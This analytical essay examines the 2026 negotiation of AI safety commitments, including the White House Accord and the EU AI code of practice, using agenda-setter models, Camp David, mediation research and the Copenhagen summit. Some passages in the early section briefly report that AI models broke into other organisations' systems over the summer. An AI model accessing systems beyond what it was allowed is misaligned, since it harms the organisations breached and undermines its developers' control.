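Studies of pollution suggest that the threat of regulation matters a good deal. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* found that the threat significantly reduced emissions, while voluntary commitments had little effect. In September 2026, however, the president who convened the developers opposed new AI rules. If a federal law had only a 5% chance of passing and would cost a company 100, the company should have accepted voluntary commitments costing at most 5, which is enough for two of the measures in the ten-measure example.

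The threat account therefore predicts that companies will sign a weak deal rather than refuse to sign, and the Accord, which lets them choose their own auditors, is fairly weak. But this is poor evidence for the account, because a company that signed only for the praise would also have wanted an undemanding text. The threat also didn't depend entirely on Trump. Thune expected Congress to legislate eventually, Sacks had warned of what a later administration might do, and a company planning several years ahead would take both seriously.

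Zuckerberg and Huang also had an industry watchdog to avoid, as well as a law. The plan for the watchdog had collapsed, but it might have returned after the summer's break-ins by AI models if the industry had offered nothing else. Four layers of company-run controls were a much milder alternative. No source attributes this reasoning to either man, though it fits their opposition to the watchdog and their work on the Accord.

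Anthropic had already seen the government restrict its models without any new law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required an export licence before any foreign national, even one inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic said this effectively forced it to disable Fable 5, and the restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. The company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. Its rivals therefore also had some reason to worry. However, no report directly links the export controls to Anthropic's decision to sign.

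State AI legislation was another possible motive. In April 2026 the White House had pressed Republican state lawmakers to change their AI bills. A voluntary accord can't override a state law, but a signatory could tell state legislators that it already has auditors and controls. A company whose models had broken into other organisations' systems might also want to show investigators or a court that it had since accepted outside checks. Both motives are plausible, but reports on the signing don't document either one, and the second would do little to explain why Nvidia signed, since it mainly sells chips.

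Public alarm is a better documented reason. Basu described the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Executives have an incentive to talk this way at a ceremony, so these statements are limited evidence of their private views. Still, public alarm gives companies a reason to act whatever the president thinks, because worried customers can leave and voters can elect people who want stricter rules.

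Planned share offerings may have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to sign. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported, citing Reuters. An outside audit might make that warning easier for investors to accept. Altman said OpenAI would delay its offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. But Google, Meta and Nvidia were already publicly traded, and an offering can also make a company cautious about promises, since investors may sue if its public statements prove false.

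The signatories had already received public praise in September when officials called them back on 3 December. All six companies sent representatives and agreed to dates for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards, although a federal law seemed no closer. A company that wanted only publicity could have resisted those dates. The companies' agreement suggests that they also valued good relations with an administration that could restrict their products, or that the new deadlines required little they had not already planned.

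## How much influence comes from writing the draft?

A drafter has the most influence when the other parties can only accept the text or walk away. The drafter has much less when they can amend the text, or when a law will almost certainly follow a refusal. A 1978 paper on local budgets explains why. In September 1978, American diplomats at Camp David wrote a peace agreement using a method that doesn't let the parties edit the draft themselves.

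### The agenda-setter model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied towns where an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. They called this official the agenda setter and assumed the setter wants the largest budget possible. If residents vote no, the town gets a fallback budget set by law, such as last year's figure or nothing. Residents cannot propose a different figure, so they approve any budget they prefer to the fallback. The setter therefore proposes the largest budget that half the voters will accept.

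The setter can ask for more when the fallback is worse. In one of the paper's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is nearly useless, voters will approve a very expensive new one, even if all of them would have preferred something cheaper. Romer and Rosenthal also suggested a test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on what it had spent in 1916. If the theory is right, districts that spent little then should spend more now, because their voters face a worse outcome if they refuse. They had not yet run the test, so the paper is theory rather than evidence about how towns behave.

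Applied to voluntary commitments, this result means that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal gets the version it likes best among those that the needed parties prefer to no deal. But a voluntary commitment covers only the companies that sign it, whereas a town's vote also binds the residents on the losing side. A government can also sometimes make refusal less attractive by threatening a law, while the setter in the paper cannot change what happens if the proposal is rejected.

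### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a text's strictness runs from 0 to 10 and that every firm's current practice is 2. Firms A, B and C prefer 8, 5 and 3, and the government prefers 9. Each party's loss is the distance between the outcome and its preferred point. A party signs if the text leaves it at least as well off as no deal would.

Without a deal, practice stays at 2, which is 1 point from C's preferred 3. C therefore accepts anything from 2 to 4. B accepts anything up to 8, and A accepts any text stricter than current practice. If the government drafts and needs all three signatures, it can get at most 4. If C drafts, it proposes 3, and the others sign because 3 is closer to what they want than 2 is.

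Now suppose that refusal has a 50% chance of leading to a law at 7, and that practice otherwise stays at 2. C expects to lose 2.5 by refusing (half of 4 plus half of 1), so it will accept a text as strict as 5.5. C must also raise its own draft to 4.5, because A now expects to lose only 3.5 by refusing (half of 1 plus half of 6) and will reject anything lower.

| Who drafts, if all three must sign | Text with no threat | Text with a 50% chance of a law at 7 |
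|---|---|---|
| Government | 4 | 5.5 |
| Firm A | 4 | 5.5 |
| Firm B | 4 | 5 |
| Firm C | 3 | 4.5 |

With these numbers, the threat of a law matters more than who writes the draft. The threat raises both the government's draft and C's by 1.5, while having the government write the draft instead of C adds only 1. If the chance of a law rose to 90%, the government would propose 6.7 and C 6.5, so it would hardly matter who wrote the text. The threat also gives A some leverage, because without it A would sign any text from C that improved on present practice at all.

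### Every firm, or only the willing ones?

The government can get a much stricter text if it needs fewer signatures. If only A and B have to sign and there is no threat of a law, it can propose 8. Oddly, the 50% threat lowers that figure to 7.5, because B prefers a law at 7 to present practice and so would lose less if the talks failed.

Which deal is better depends on where the danger comes from. The stricter text moves two firms from 2 to 8, a total gain of 12 points, while the weaker text moves three firms from 2 to 4, a total gain of 6. But under the stricter text, C, the firm least willing to take precautions, stays at 2. If one careless developer could cause a disaster for everyone, the weaker text with all three signatures may be safer. If the precautions mainly protect each developer's own customers, the stricter text is better. The example assumes that A and B don't mind C's absence,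 although C could undercut them on price or release its models sooner.

On Romer and Rosenthal's logic, collecting all three signatures at 4 makes it harder for a convener to get more later, because a better fallback limits what the convener can win next. Once practice has reached 4, C will accept nothing stricter and B will accept at most 6 instead of 8. People who defend a modest agreement as a first step therefore need to explain why the reluctant firms would take a second one. They might point to a new regulatory threat, or to an accident that changes what those firms want.

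Zuckerberg wanted an accord for the whole industry, which suggests that he wrote it with the most reluctant companies in mind. Microsoft and Amazon still did not join, so the signatories may have accepted weaker terms for a wide membership they did not get. But a stricter text might have lost other companies too.

### What the model leaves out

Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left coalitions, vote trading and uncertainty out of their model. Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), covers uncertain turnout and a setter who can go back to the voters in a series of elections. AI negotiations differ from the model in other ways, some of which greatly reduce the drafter's advantage.

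C loses its advantage as drafter if B can propose amendments. If B proposes changing C's draft from 3 to 4, the government and A will support the change, and C is no worse off than it would be without a deal. Research on legislatures is more mixed. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, earlier theorists, who assumed one particular way of ordering the votes, argued that an agenda setter has almost dictatorial power if members vote for what they like best at each stage, and considerably less if they think ahead. Under other procedures that parliaments commonly use, the setter regains some influence even over members who think ahead. In a private negotiation, no rule guarantees a vote on an amendment, and the drafter may leave it out.

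Vague wording lets parties sign the same text while expecting different things. If A reads "appropriate testing" as 7 and C reads it as 3, both can sign, and C will barely change its behaviour. Undefined terms also transfer influence from whoever writes them to whoever applies them later. One example is "state-of-the-art" in the review framework, as reported in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Five Democratic senators seem to have recognised the problem. In a 3 August letter described by Campus Technology, they asked how the administration would classify models as national security risks, which agencies would decide and how a developer could appeal.

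Parties can also trade one issue for another. In the example with no threat, C would lose 3 points with a text at 6 and 1 point with no deal. C would still sign if it gained 2 points on another issue, such as from an exemption it badly wanted. The freedom to continue A/B tests, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google obtained in the review framework, may have been part of such a trade, although no report mentions anything they gave in return.

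Finally, the drafter in the example knows exactly what each firm will accept. Real drafters have to guess, and C has good reason to say it cannot go beyond 3 even if it can. If the government believes a bluff, it gives up a point it could have won, but if it wrongly assumes C is bluffing, it may lose C's signature.

### The single-text procedure at Camp David

In the single-text procedure, a third party writes one draft and asks each side separately what is wrong with it. The third party revises the draft and repeats the process until it can make no further improvement, and only then asks the parties for a yes or a no. The negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton, uses Camp David as an example. According to LitCharts' study guide to the book, Fisher took part in the drafting there, so the handbook's assessment of how well the method worked is not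 independent.

President Jimmy Carter brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, in Maryland, on 5 September 1978. He and his national security adviser thought a president's mediation could overcome the two men's bad chemistry, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Two Weeks at Camp David*. Within days, Sadat and Begin were no longer speaking to each other. DocsTeach's *Jimmy Carter's Handwritten Notes About a "Framework for a Settlement..."* describes how Carter then went back and forth between them while his team met each delegation separately.

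The Americans learned from these separate meetings what each side could accept. Sadat went further and negotiated with them without keeping his own delegation informed, according to the Center for Israel Education's *September 11, 1978*. His diplomats could keep arguing for a hard line while Carter learned where Sadat would compromise. Sadat would have found it much harder to put the same concessions into an Egyptian draft, because both his delegation and the Israelis would have read it.

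At Camp David in 1978, the Americans wrote the drafts. The Office of the Historian's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace* lists a text that Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, drafted on 9 September. President Carter drafted a framework for the Sinai, the Egyptian territory that Israel occupied. *“Getting Control” at Camp David (June–September 1978)*, a reader's notes on a historian's account, suggests that Carter rewrote every draft because he insisted on keeping control of the single text. That is a weak source, but the official record does contain several annotated drafts of both agreements.

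The two leaders signed on 17 September, after several rounds of revision. That afternoon, Carter was still discussing the wording of an American letter with two members of the Israeli delegation. The Office of the Historian quotes a description of the discussion as "another tense moment".

Collecting criticism improves a text mainly for the parties who are asked for it. Quandt (2016) judges that the Camp David accords succeeded only in resolving the dispute between Egypt and Israel, and that the plan for Palestinian self-rule in the West Bank and Gaza was never put into effect. The Palestinians had no delegation at Camp David, so the Americans could not ask them what was wrong with a draft. Their absence is hardly the only reason the plan failed.

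### Why the method helps parties with fewer lawyers

If six companies exchange rival drafts, each company has to check five others, and any of the fifteen pairs of drafts may conflict. A company with a large legal department can produce a complete text overnight. The others may then argue over its clauses because they have no alternatives ready.

With a single text, a third party holds six conversations in each round, and a company only has to explain its objection. Suppose a draft allows outside auditors to copy a model's weights, and a start-up objects that a theft from the auditor would ruin the company. The third party can rewrite the clause so that auditors work on the developer's own computers. The start-up has then changed the text without needing a lawyer to draft the alternative.

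A large company keeps some advantages, since its lawyers will notice implications that others miss and can offer polished wording that a hurried drafter may copy. The third party also gains power, because the others must take or leave its final version. In the worked example without a threat, a mediator minimizing the four parties' combined loss would propose 4. The government, A and B would prefer this to C's draft, so the procedure can stop C from exploiting its position as drafter. But 4 is still within C's limit, and C would choose no deal over any proposal beyond it.

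### What the drafter's identity suggests about the 2026 texts

The two American texts of 2026 each began with one draft, but neither draft came from a third party. Zuckerberg drafted the Accord, which his own company had to follow, and government officials wrote the review framework, under which their government would carry out the reviews. The Ditchley Foundation's role in the Dumfries House Principles was closer to the Camp David method, because the foundation did not have to keep the promises it wrote down.

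Officials collected criticism of the review framework from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the August briefing that these companies and Meta had not seen the details. The three may have commented on a draft without seeing the finished version. If so, officials alone decided which edits to keep.

The three companies also submitted their edits jointly, so officials saw only what these competitors had already agreed among themselves. Google might have accepted a clause that Anthropic opposed, but officials could not have learned this from the edits. Carter, by contrast, heard from Egypt and Israel separately and could look for terms that suited both.

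In the model, when there is little threat of a law, a firm that wants strict rules will sign almost anything that improves on present practice, so the drafter has no need to offer it more. This suggests that Amodei's signature on the Accord shows at most that he preferred it to nothing, which is consistent with his calling it only a start. He may also have signed for reasons the model leaves out, such as wanting good relations with the president.

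The government may likewise have more influence than its role in the drafting suggests. Campus Technology points out that the government's purchases and research funding also give it leverage over developers. The administration has not confirmed that it tied the review framework to either.

### Why the final text cannot show who moved whom

In the worked example without a threat, the government, A and B would all write a text at 4, so no one could tell from the signed version which of them had drafted it. The same problem affects the Accord. Its mild terms may reflect a victory for Zuckerberg over a government that wanted more, but if the president's own preference was closer to 3 than to 9, his officials would have written much the same text without Zuckerberg's help.

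The earlier proposals give only limited evidence of how much the companies influenced the order. In early May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the options for the executive order included a formal government review of new models, but that some officials wanted first access to the models without any power to block a release. The June order, which made review voluntary, is close to what those officials wanted. The companies' lobbying may have helped them prevail over their colleagues, or they may have been winning already. White House officials had also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by the time of the May report, so even the plans it described could partly reflect what those companies had said.

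Camp David shows how much evidence it takes to determine who influenced a text. In the marked-up Sinai draft on the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* page, Carter changed the earliest date for Israel's interim withdrawal from six months after the treaty to three. The final text alone would not show that he had considered six months, and even the draft does not show who wanted the change. Carter could have made it at Egypt's request or on his own initiative. Historians can look for the answer in his notes of the discussions and in the diary entries he dictated from them a couple of times a day, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes.

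The only comparable public information about the American texts of 2026 concerns the A/B testing exemption, where reporters learned both what the three companies asked for and how the White House answered. It is still hard to judge the companies' influence from one success, because they had a good deal of influence over the text if they asked for only two changes, but the exemption may have been a minor concession if they asked for twenty.

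## Can a government shape the text and still be seen as neutral?

Developers have little reason to see a convening government as neutral, since it may also regulate them, buy from them and want them to beat foreign rivals. Research on peace talks suggests this matters less than one might expect, because a mediator with known sympathies is sometimes easier to believe than one who only wants a deal. The European Union instead had independent experts write its code of practice for general-purpose AI, but industry and campaigners each said the process favoured the other side.

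### Messages, proposals and threats

A mediator can help just by carrying messages and keeping the parties talking, as when an official tells Google what worries Anthropic about a draft. Researchers call this facilitation. In formulation, the mediator also proposes terms, such as a compromise clause. In manipulation, the mediator uses rewards and threats to push the parties towards an outcome it favours, for example by hinting at export controls. Mediators often combine the three.

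Third parties mediated in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996, according to a count that Fey and Ramsay cite. Using data on crises from 1918 to 2001, Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues found in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006) that manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement and on whether mediation helped to end the crisis. Facilitation did most to keep tension low afterwards. They concluded that mediators should use a balance of styles.

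In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) also report experiments with human subjects, in which mediation shortened the crises and left the parties more satisfied. They too found that manipulation managed crises better than facilitation. A review for Sweden's aid-evaluation committee, EBA (2017), reports that coercive mediation produces faster agreements, but that only some scholars think it makes the peace less durable. If it does, that is probably because a party that signs out of fear has less reason to comply once the mediator has left.

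A government that threatens AI developers may similarly get commitments signed sooner but see weaker compliance later. The comparison is loose, though. Mediators choose which crises to enter, so powerful states may have picked those where a deal was already close. A developer quietly neglecting an audit is also very different from a country going back to war.

### Why parties want a neutral convener

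Negotiators often hide how much they would concede. Suppose one developer would accept outside audits and another would accept a reporting rule, but each denies it in the hope of a better deal. The talks may collapse even though both would have signed the same text. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) gives this risk as one of the main reasons states appoint a chair. Each state tells the chair privately what it can accept, and the chair looks for terms they can all accept.

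This works only if the parties trust the chair with what they reveal. A start-up that tells the Commerce Department it could afford an audit may find audits required in the next draft, or in a bill. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, studied global climate talks and found that negotiators let a chair go beyond procedure when they think she is competent and acts in good faith and in everyone's interest. A government can meet that standard more easily than strict neutrality, because an official can hold firm opinions about AI and still deal fairly with companies that don't share them.

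The political scientist Oran Young set a stricter standard in 1967, arguing that a third party is useful only if the others see it as having nothing to gain from helping either side. Kydd (2003) quotes Young in *Which Side Are You On?* but argues that such a mediator is useless for one important task.

### Why a biased mediator can be easier to believe

The mediator's task is to warn one side that its opponent will fight unless given a concession. Suppose the mediator wants only to prevent a war, but privately thinks the opponent would back down. If the mediator says so, the listener will offer less, which makes war more likely. The mediator therefore has a reason to claim that the opponent will fight, whatever the mediator believes. The listener can work this out and will ignore the warning even when it is true.

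A mediator that favours one side has a reason not to exaggerate the opponent's strength, because doing so could push the favoured side into an unnecessary concession. The mediator would tell that side if the opponent looked weak, so that side can believe the mediator when it says the opponent looks strong.

In the example behind Kydd's figures, two sides dispute territory worth 1. The listener holds 0.6 of it and thinks the opponent is equally likely to accept this division or fight over it. The mediator has a hint about which is true, and the hint is right 60% of the time. If the hint is that the opponent will not fight and the mediator passes it on, then under Kydd's formulas the listener offers the opponent 0.50 and the chance of war is 20%. If the mediator lies and warns of a fight, the listener offers 0.58 and the chance of war falls to about 3%.

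To tell the truth here, the mediator must care about the listener's share at least 78% as much as the listener does. It can also be too biased. Above 138%, it would start to hide real dangers so that the listener conceded less. (Both limits assume that a war would cost the mediator as much as the listener.)

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was accurate, but Haig sympathised with the British and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and Russian officials warned Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was known to side with Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's proposals. He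 had also endured months of bombing by then, and Kydd notes that another scholar doubts whether Russia still supported him.

Kydd cites two statistical studies that offer some support. In one, conflicts lasted longer when the outsiders who intervened were neutral. In the other, which covered crises from 1918 to 1988, a challenger allied to the mediator tended to do worse. But he concedes that many of those mediators were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats on their allies instead of persuading them.

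### A government with several interests

Kydd's argument applies when an official tells a reluctant developer that a rival will refuse to sign without an outside audit, or that Congress will act if the talks fail. An official who has already announced a signing ceremony wants a deal above all, so the developer should be sceptical of either claim. A company that dislikes regulation would more readily believe a warning about Congress from officials who also dislike it. The Trump administration was therefore probably better placed than Biden's to persuade Meta that Congress would act, while Biden's officials would have been better placed to tell Anthropic that stricter terms would drive the other companies away.

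A convener therefore can't rely on one set of sympathies to be believed by both companies. Kydd mentions a possible exception, in which the mediator sides with one party on one issue and with its opponent on another. Different offices of the same government might have a similar effect. In 2026 the opponents of Trump's first draft order found sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dealt with the cyber director's office. Each group may have had officials it was inclined to believe, but neither had much reason to see the White House as a whole as neutral.

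The government's roles as customer and regulator complicate matters further. As a customer, it may want fewer restrictions on how its agencies use a model, which was the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. After that dispute, Anthropic would have had good reason to discount what defence officials told it about its rivals. As a regulator, the government can act on its own, as it did when it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Once the government has carried out a threat, a company doesn't need to trust officials to see that the threat is real. Kydd deliberately leaves threats, rewards and proposals out of his model.

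He also predicts that a party concedes more when a successful mediator is on its side. The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't obviously fit, since Zuckerberg and Huang had ties to the administration and got terms close to what they wanted. But no report suggests that officials urged either man to concede, so the Accord is a weak test of the prediction.

### What the chair knows and controls

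Even a convener with no strong views gains influence by running the talks. Tallberg argues that a chair knows more than the parties about what each of them will accept, and often more about the subject and the rules of procedure. The chair also controls how often the parties meet, who speaks, whether they work from rival proposals or a single text, and how to summarise what they have agreed. It can use these advantages to find a deal the parties would have missed, and then choose the version it likes best.

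In the earlier example, when there is no threat of a law, the three firms prefer strictness levels of 3, 5 and 8. The most reluctant firm will accept at most 4, so if all three must sign, a sensible chair will propose something between 3 and 4. If that firm has revealed its limit only to the chair, the chair can present 3 as the best available text, and the others can't tell that 4 was possible. If only the two more willing firms need to sign, the range is 5 to 8, which gives the chair three times as much room to follow its own preferences. This matches Tallberg's claim that a chair has less influence when everyone must agree.

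States in international bodies can also restrain the chair by rotating the position, electing someone from a country with little at stake, limiting the chair's term, or appointing co-chairs to watch one another. Tallberg examined negotiations that Germany and France chaired during their EU presidencies, and argued that the office helped the country holding it to secure agreements and to influence who gained from them. In his 2006 article, he also describes a rival theory, in which chairs try to be impartial because others expect it, and lose their authority if they are not.

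Developers have few of these protections. They don't elect the government that convenes them and can't replace it partway through the talks. They can refuse to sign, or complain publicly and hope that officials care about being seen as fair. In Europe, the convener handed the drafting to others.

### How the EU delegated the draft

The EU's AI Act already imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the code was meant to explain how to meet them. The European Commission announced in 2024 that its AI Office would appoint independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who would gather submissions and write the drafts. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risks, meaning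 large-scale dangers from the most advanced models.

The table draws on Commission notices and Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice including transparency obligations*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting online, with nearly 1,000 participants |
| 23 October 2024 | Workshop for companies that provide models |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
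| 19 December 2024 | Second draft; comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft; comments due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for these providers begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them, including with fines |

The participants included developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders, civil society groups and member states. They had less than three weeks to comment on the third draft, and comments on the second were due just after the Christmas holidays. A company with a European policy team could meet these deadlines far more easily than a small nonprofit.

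The chairs had little time between the first and second drafts, so they mostly added detail and clarified what they had written. They said in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that it "significantly advances the content" of the second, and they published explanations alongside it for readers who had not followed the process. The work of the four groups became three separately authored chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. This division later allowed a company to accept one chapter without the others.

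Providers also had their own workshops, which the European Commission called "crucial" because companies could discuss the drafts directly with the chairs. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it, and the AI Office wrote general minutes for everyone else involved in drafting the code. The workshops resemble the separate meetings at Camp David, except that the AI Office was also the companies' future enforcer. If its staff were in the room to take the minutes, the companies may well have been less candid about their difficulties than the chairs needed them to be.

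### Complaints from both sides

The chairs' independence did not stop the lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU. Another lobby paper on that draft, the *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* in the German parliament's lobby register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warned of "possibly dangerous rules". This wording suggests that the writer saw the experts as opponents rather than as neutral.

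The American government also sent the Commission a letter against the code through its mission to the EU, Euronews (2025) reported. The same article covered an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Drawing on interviews and lobby papers, the groups concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had succeeded in weakening the rules for advanced AI.

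In June the same groups complained to the European Ombudsman that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). At the end of the month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

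Complaints from both sides don't prove that a process was fair, since one side may have better grounds. The campaigners' complaint about access has a solid basis, because the Commission advertised the provider workshops in its own notices. But companies would have to apply the code if they signed it, and they could refuse to sign, so the chairs had good reason to ask them what would work in practice. Member states' representatives had a workshop too. The later access that Nemitz and Oueslati describe is harder to defend, because the Commission itself granted it and other participants had no further published draft to comment on before the final text.

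### Who signed, and what has happened since

The final text was due in May but came out three weeks before the Act's duties began, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. A day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. About 26 companies were on the first list of signatories on 1 August (Kroet, 2025).

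The European Commission offered companies a clear reward for signing the code. It said it would focus enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the code, which would make its actions more predictable and reduce paperwork. A company that refused still had to obey the Act, but had to show compliance in another way. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out that the code adds no binding duties of its own. Signing was therefore a much smaller commitment than accepting a new set of rules would have been.

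By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The total had been 26 a year earlier, and the Commission does not explain the drop. Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta was not on the list. The signatories have since formed a taskforce to help them apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs it, so the office leads the discussion of what the code requires even though it gave up the drafting.

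Enforcement is still at an early stage. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). In late August the Commission asked companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was reviewing more than 30 replies by October, and its requests did not imply that any company had broken the law. Only 22 companies had signed any part of the code, so at least nine of those that replied had not.

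### What delegation bought and what it cost

Most of the leading American developers accepted the Commission's text, including two that stayed out of the White House Accord. Meta joined the Accord but did not accept the Commission's text.

| Company | EU code (by September 2026) | White House Accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign |
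| Meta, Nvidia | Not listed | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Signed |

The law probably explains more of this pattern than independent drafting does. Amazon and Microsoft had to comply with the AI Act anyway, and the code made that easier. The Act also allowed the Commission to divide up the mediator's work. Because the Act already put pressure on companies, the chairs could carry messages and propose terms without threatening anybody.

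Delegation also made the drafting more open. Anyone could compare the three published drafts with the final code, whereas the American review framework of August 2026 stayed private. But readers still can't tell from the drafts which company obtained a particular change, because the provider workshops were confidential.

The main drawback was that drafting took just over nine months, compared with five days for the Accord, which left companies very little time to study the final version before their duties began. The Commission also gave up some control over the wording, though it kept a good deal of power. It appointed the experts who chaired the drafting, so a company that distrusted the Commission had some reason to distrust them too. It also judged, with the member states' AI Board, whether their text was adequate, and it now enforces the law behind it.

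The Ditchley Foundation drafted the Dumfries House Principles, which makes them a rough test of independent drafting without a statute. The talks took about two months, according to LaCasse. Microsoft signed the ten principles a little over two months after it declined the Accord. It may have been more comfortable with a nonprofit's draft than with a competitor's, or it may have found broad principles easier to accept than a promise to hire an auditor.

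## When does surprise help a convener, and when does it backfire?

Surprise is most likely to help when the parties already know the substance of a text and trust the convener. It backfires when it looks like a way to shut them out. The fullest evidence comes from the United Nations climate summits at Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010. Both hosts produced a text late, but the parties adopted only Mexico's.

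### What lateness does to the parties

A convener uses surprise when it reveals a text, a reward or a new participant too late for the parties to organise against it. Officials might hand companies a draft on the morning of a signing, or tell them at the last minute that a rival has already agreed.

A company that dislikes an audit clause needs a few days to find out whether others dislike it too and to agree with them on different wording. Without that time, it has to choose between the convener's text and no text, which is when a drafter has the most influence. Offering a reward late works similarly. If officials offer legal protection a month ahead, campaigners have time to attack the offer and companies have time to ask for more.

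But a careful company may refuse a text it has not had time to check. In the earlier example with no threat of a law, current practice is 2 and the most reluctant firm, C, prefers 3, so it will accept a text as strict as 4. Suppose C sees the text an hour before the ceremony and thinks a vague clause is equally likely to mean 4 or 6. C now expects to lose 2 points by signing (half of 1 plus half of 3) and only 1 by refusing, so it refuses. To get C to sign, the convener would have to offer a clearer text, or a milder one that might mean 3 or 5.

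If C signs without noticing the vague clause, the dispute comes later. After Bletchley, companies and the British institute similarly disagreed about what Sunak's testing announcement required, although nobody has shown that he surprised the companies with it.

### Copenhagen: a secret that many people knew

The Copenhagen summit was supposed to settle what would follow the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. By custom, the conference could adopt decisions only by consensus. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record of the talks, *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), one working group's draft had grown to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets around disputed wording.

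*The Runaway Summit* (Meilstrup, 2010) draws on interviews with Danish ministers and officials to describe how Denmark prepared to host the UN climate summit. The Prime Minister's Office had little trust in the UN process, and in the summer of 2009 it began to write its own proposal. Staff at the UN climate secretariat and experts in Denmark's climate ministry advised against it. Over the autumn, the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, tested the proposal with other leaders, mostly from allied countries but also from Brazil, China and India. Shortly before the summit, his office invited twenty to thirty countries to discuss it. The United States, Russia and China refused to come unless they saw the text first, so the office sent it, despite a government decision not to let copies circulate.

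On the summit's second day, The Guardian published a leaked old draft containing only half of the proposal, which made Denmark appear to be abandoning the Kyoto Protocol. Campaigners had long heard that no such text existed, according to Climate Action Network's *Something really WAS rotten in Denmark* (2009). Al Gore, the former US vice president, told CNN that leaked texts were not unusual in such talks (Miller, *Tempers rise over Danish text at climate summit*, 2009).

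Some of the outrage was probably tactical. Sudan, which spoke for the main bloc of developing countries, led the protest, but Meilstrup writes that Sudan had seen the text at the meeting before the summit. *Danish Text…What Is All the Fuss from Copenhagen*, a post by the American environmental group NRDC, mocked countries that "can't remember having seen" it. Most delegations had not seen it, however, and the secrecy gave everyone a grievance. The secrecy also gave Denmark almost none of the benefits of surprise, because rumours had circulated from the start and several groups had begun writing rival drafts.

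Denmark tried again on 16 December by announcing that it would present two new texts. According to *COPENHAGEN HIGHLIGHTS*, a daily report on the talks, one delegate objected that the hosts could not put forward "text from the sky", though the Maldives wanted to consider the new texts. The argument took up most of a day. On 17 December Rasmussen gave way and said that work would continue from the working group's text, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 17 December 2009* (2009) records. Some participants regretted this, because presidents and prime ministers could not negotiate from pages full of brackets and would have to start again.

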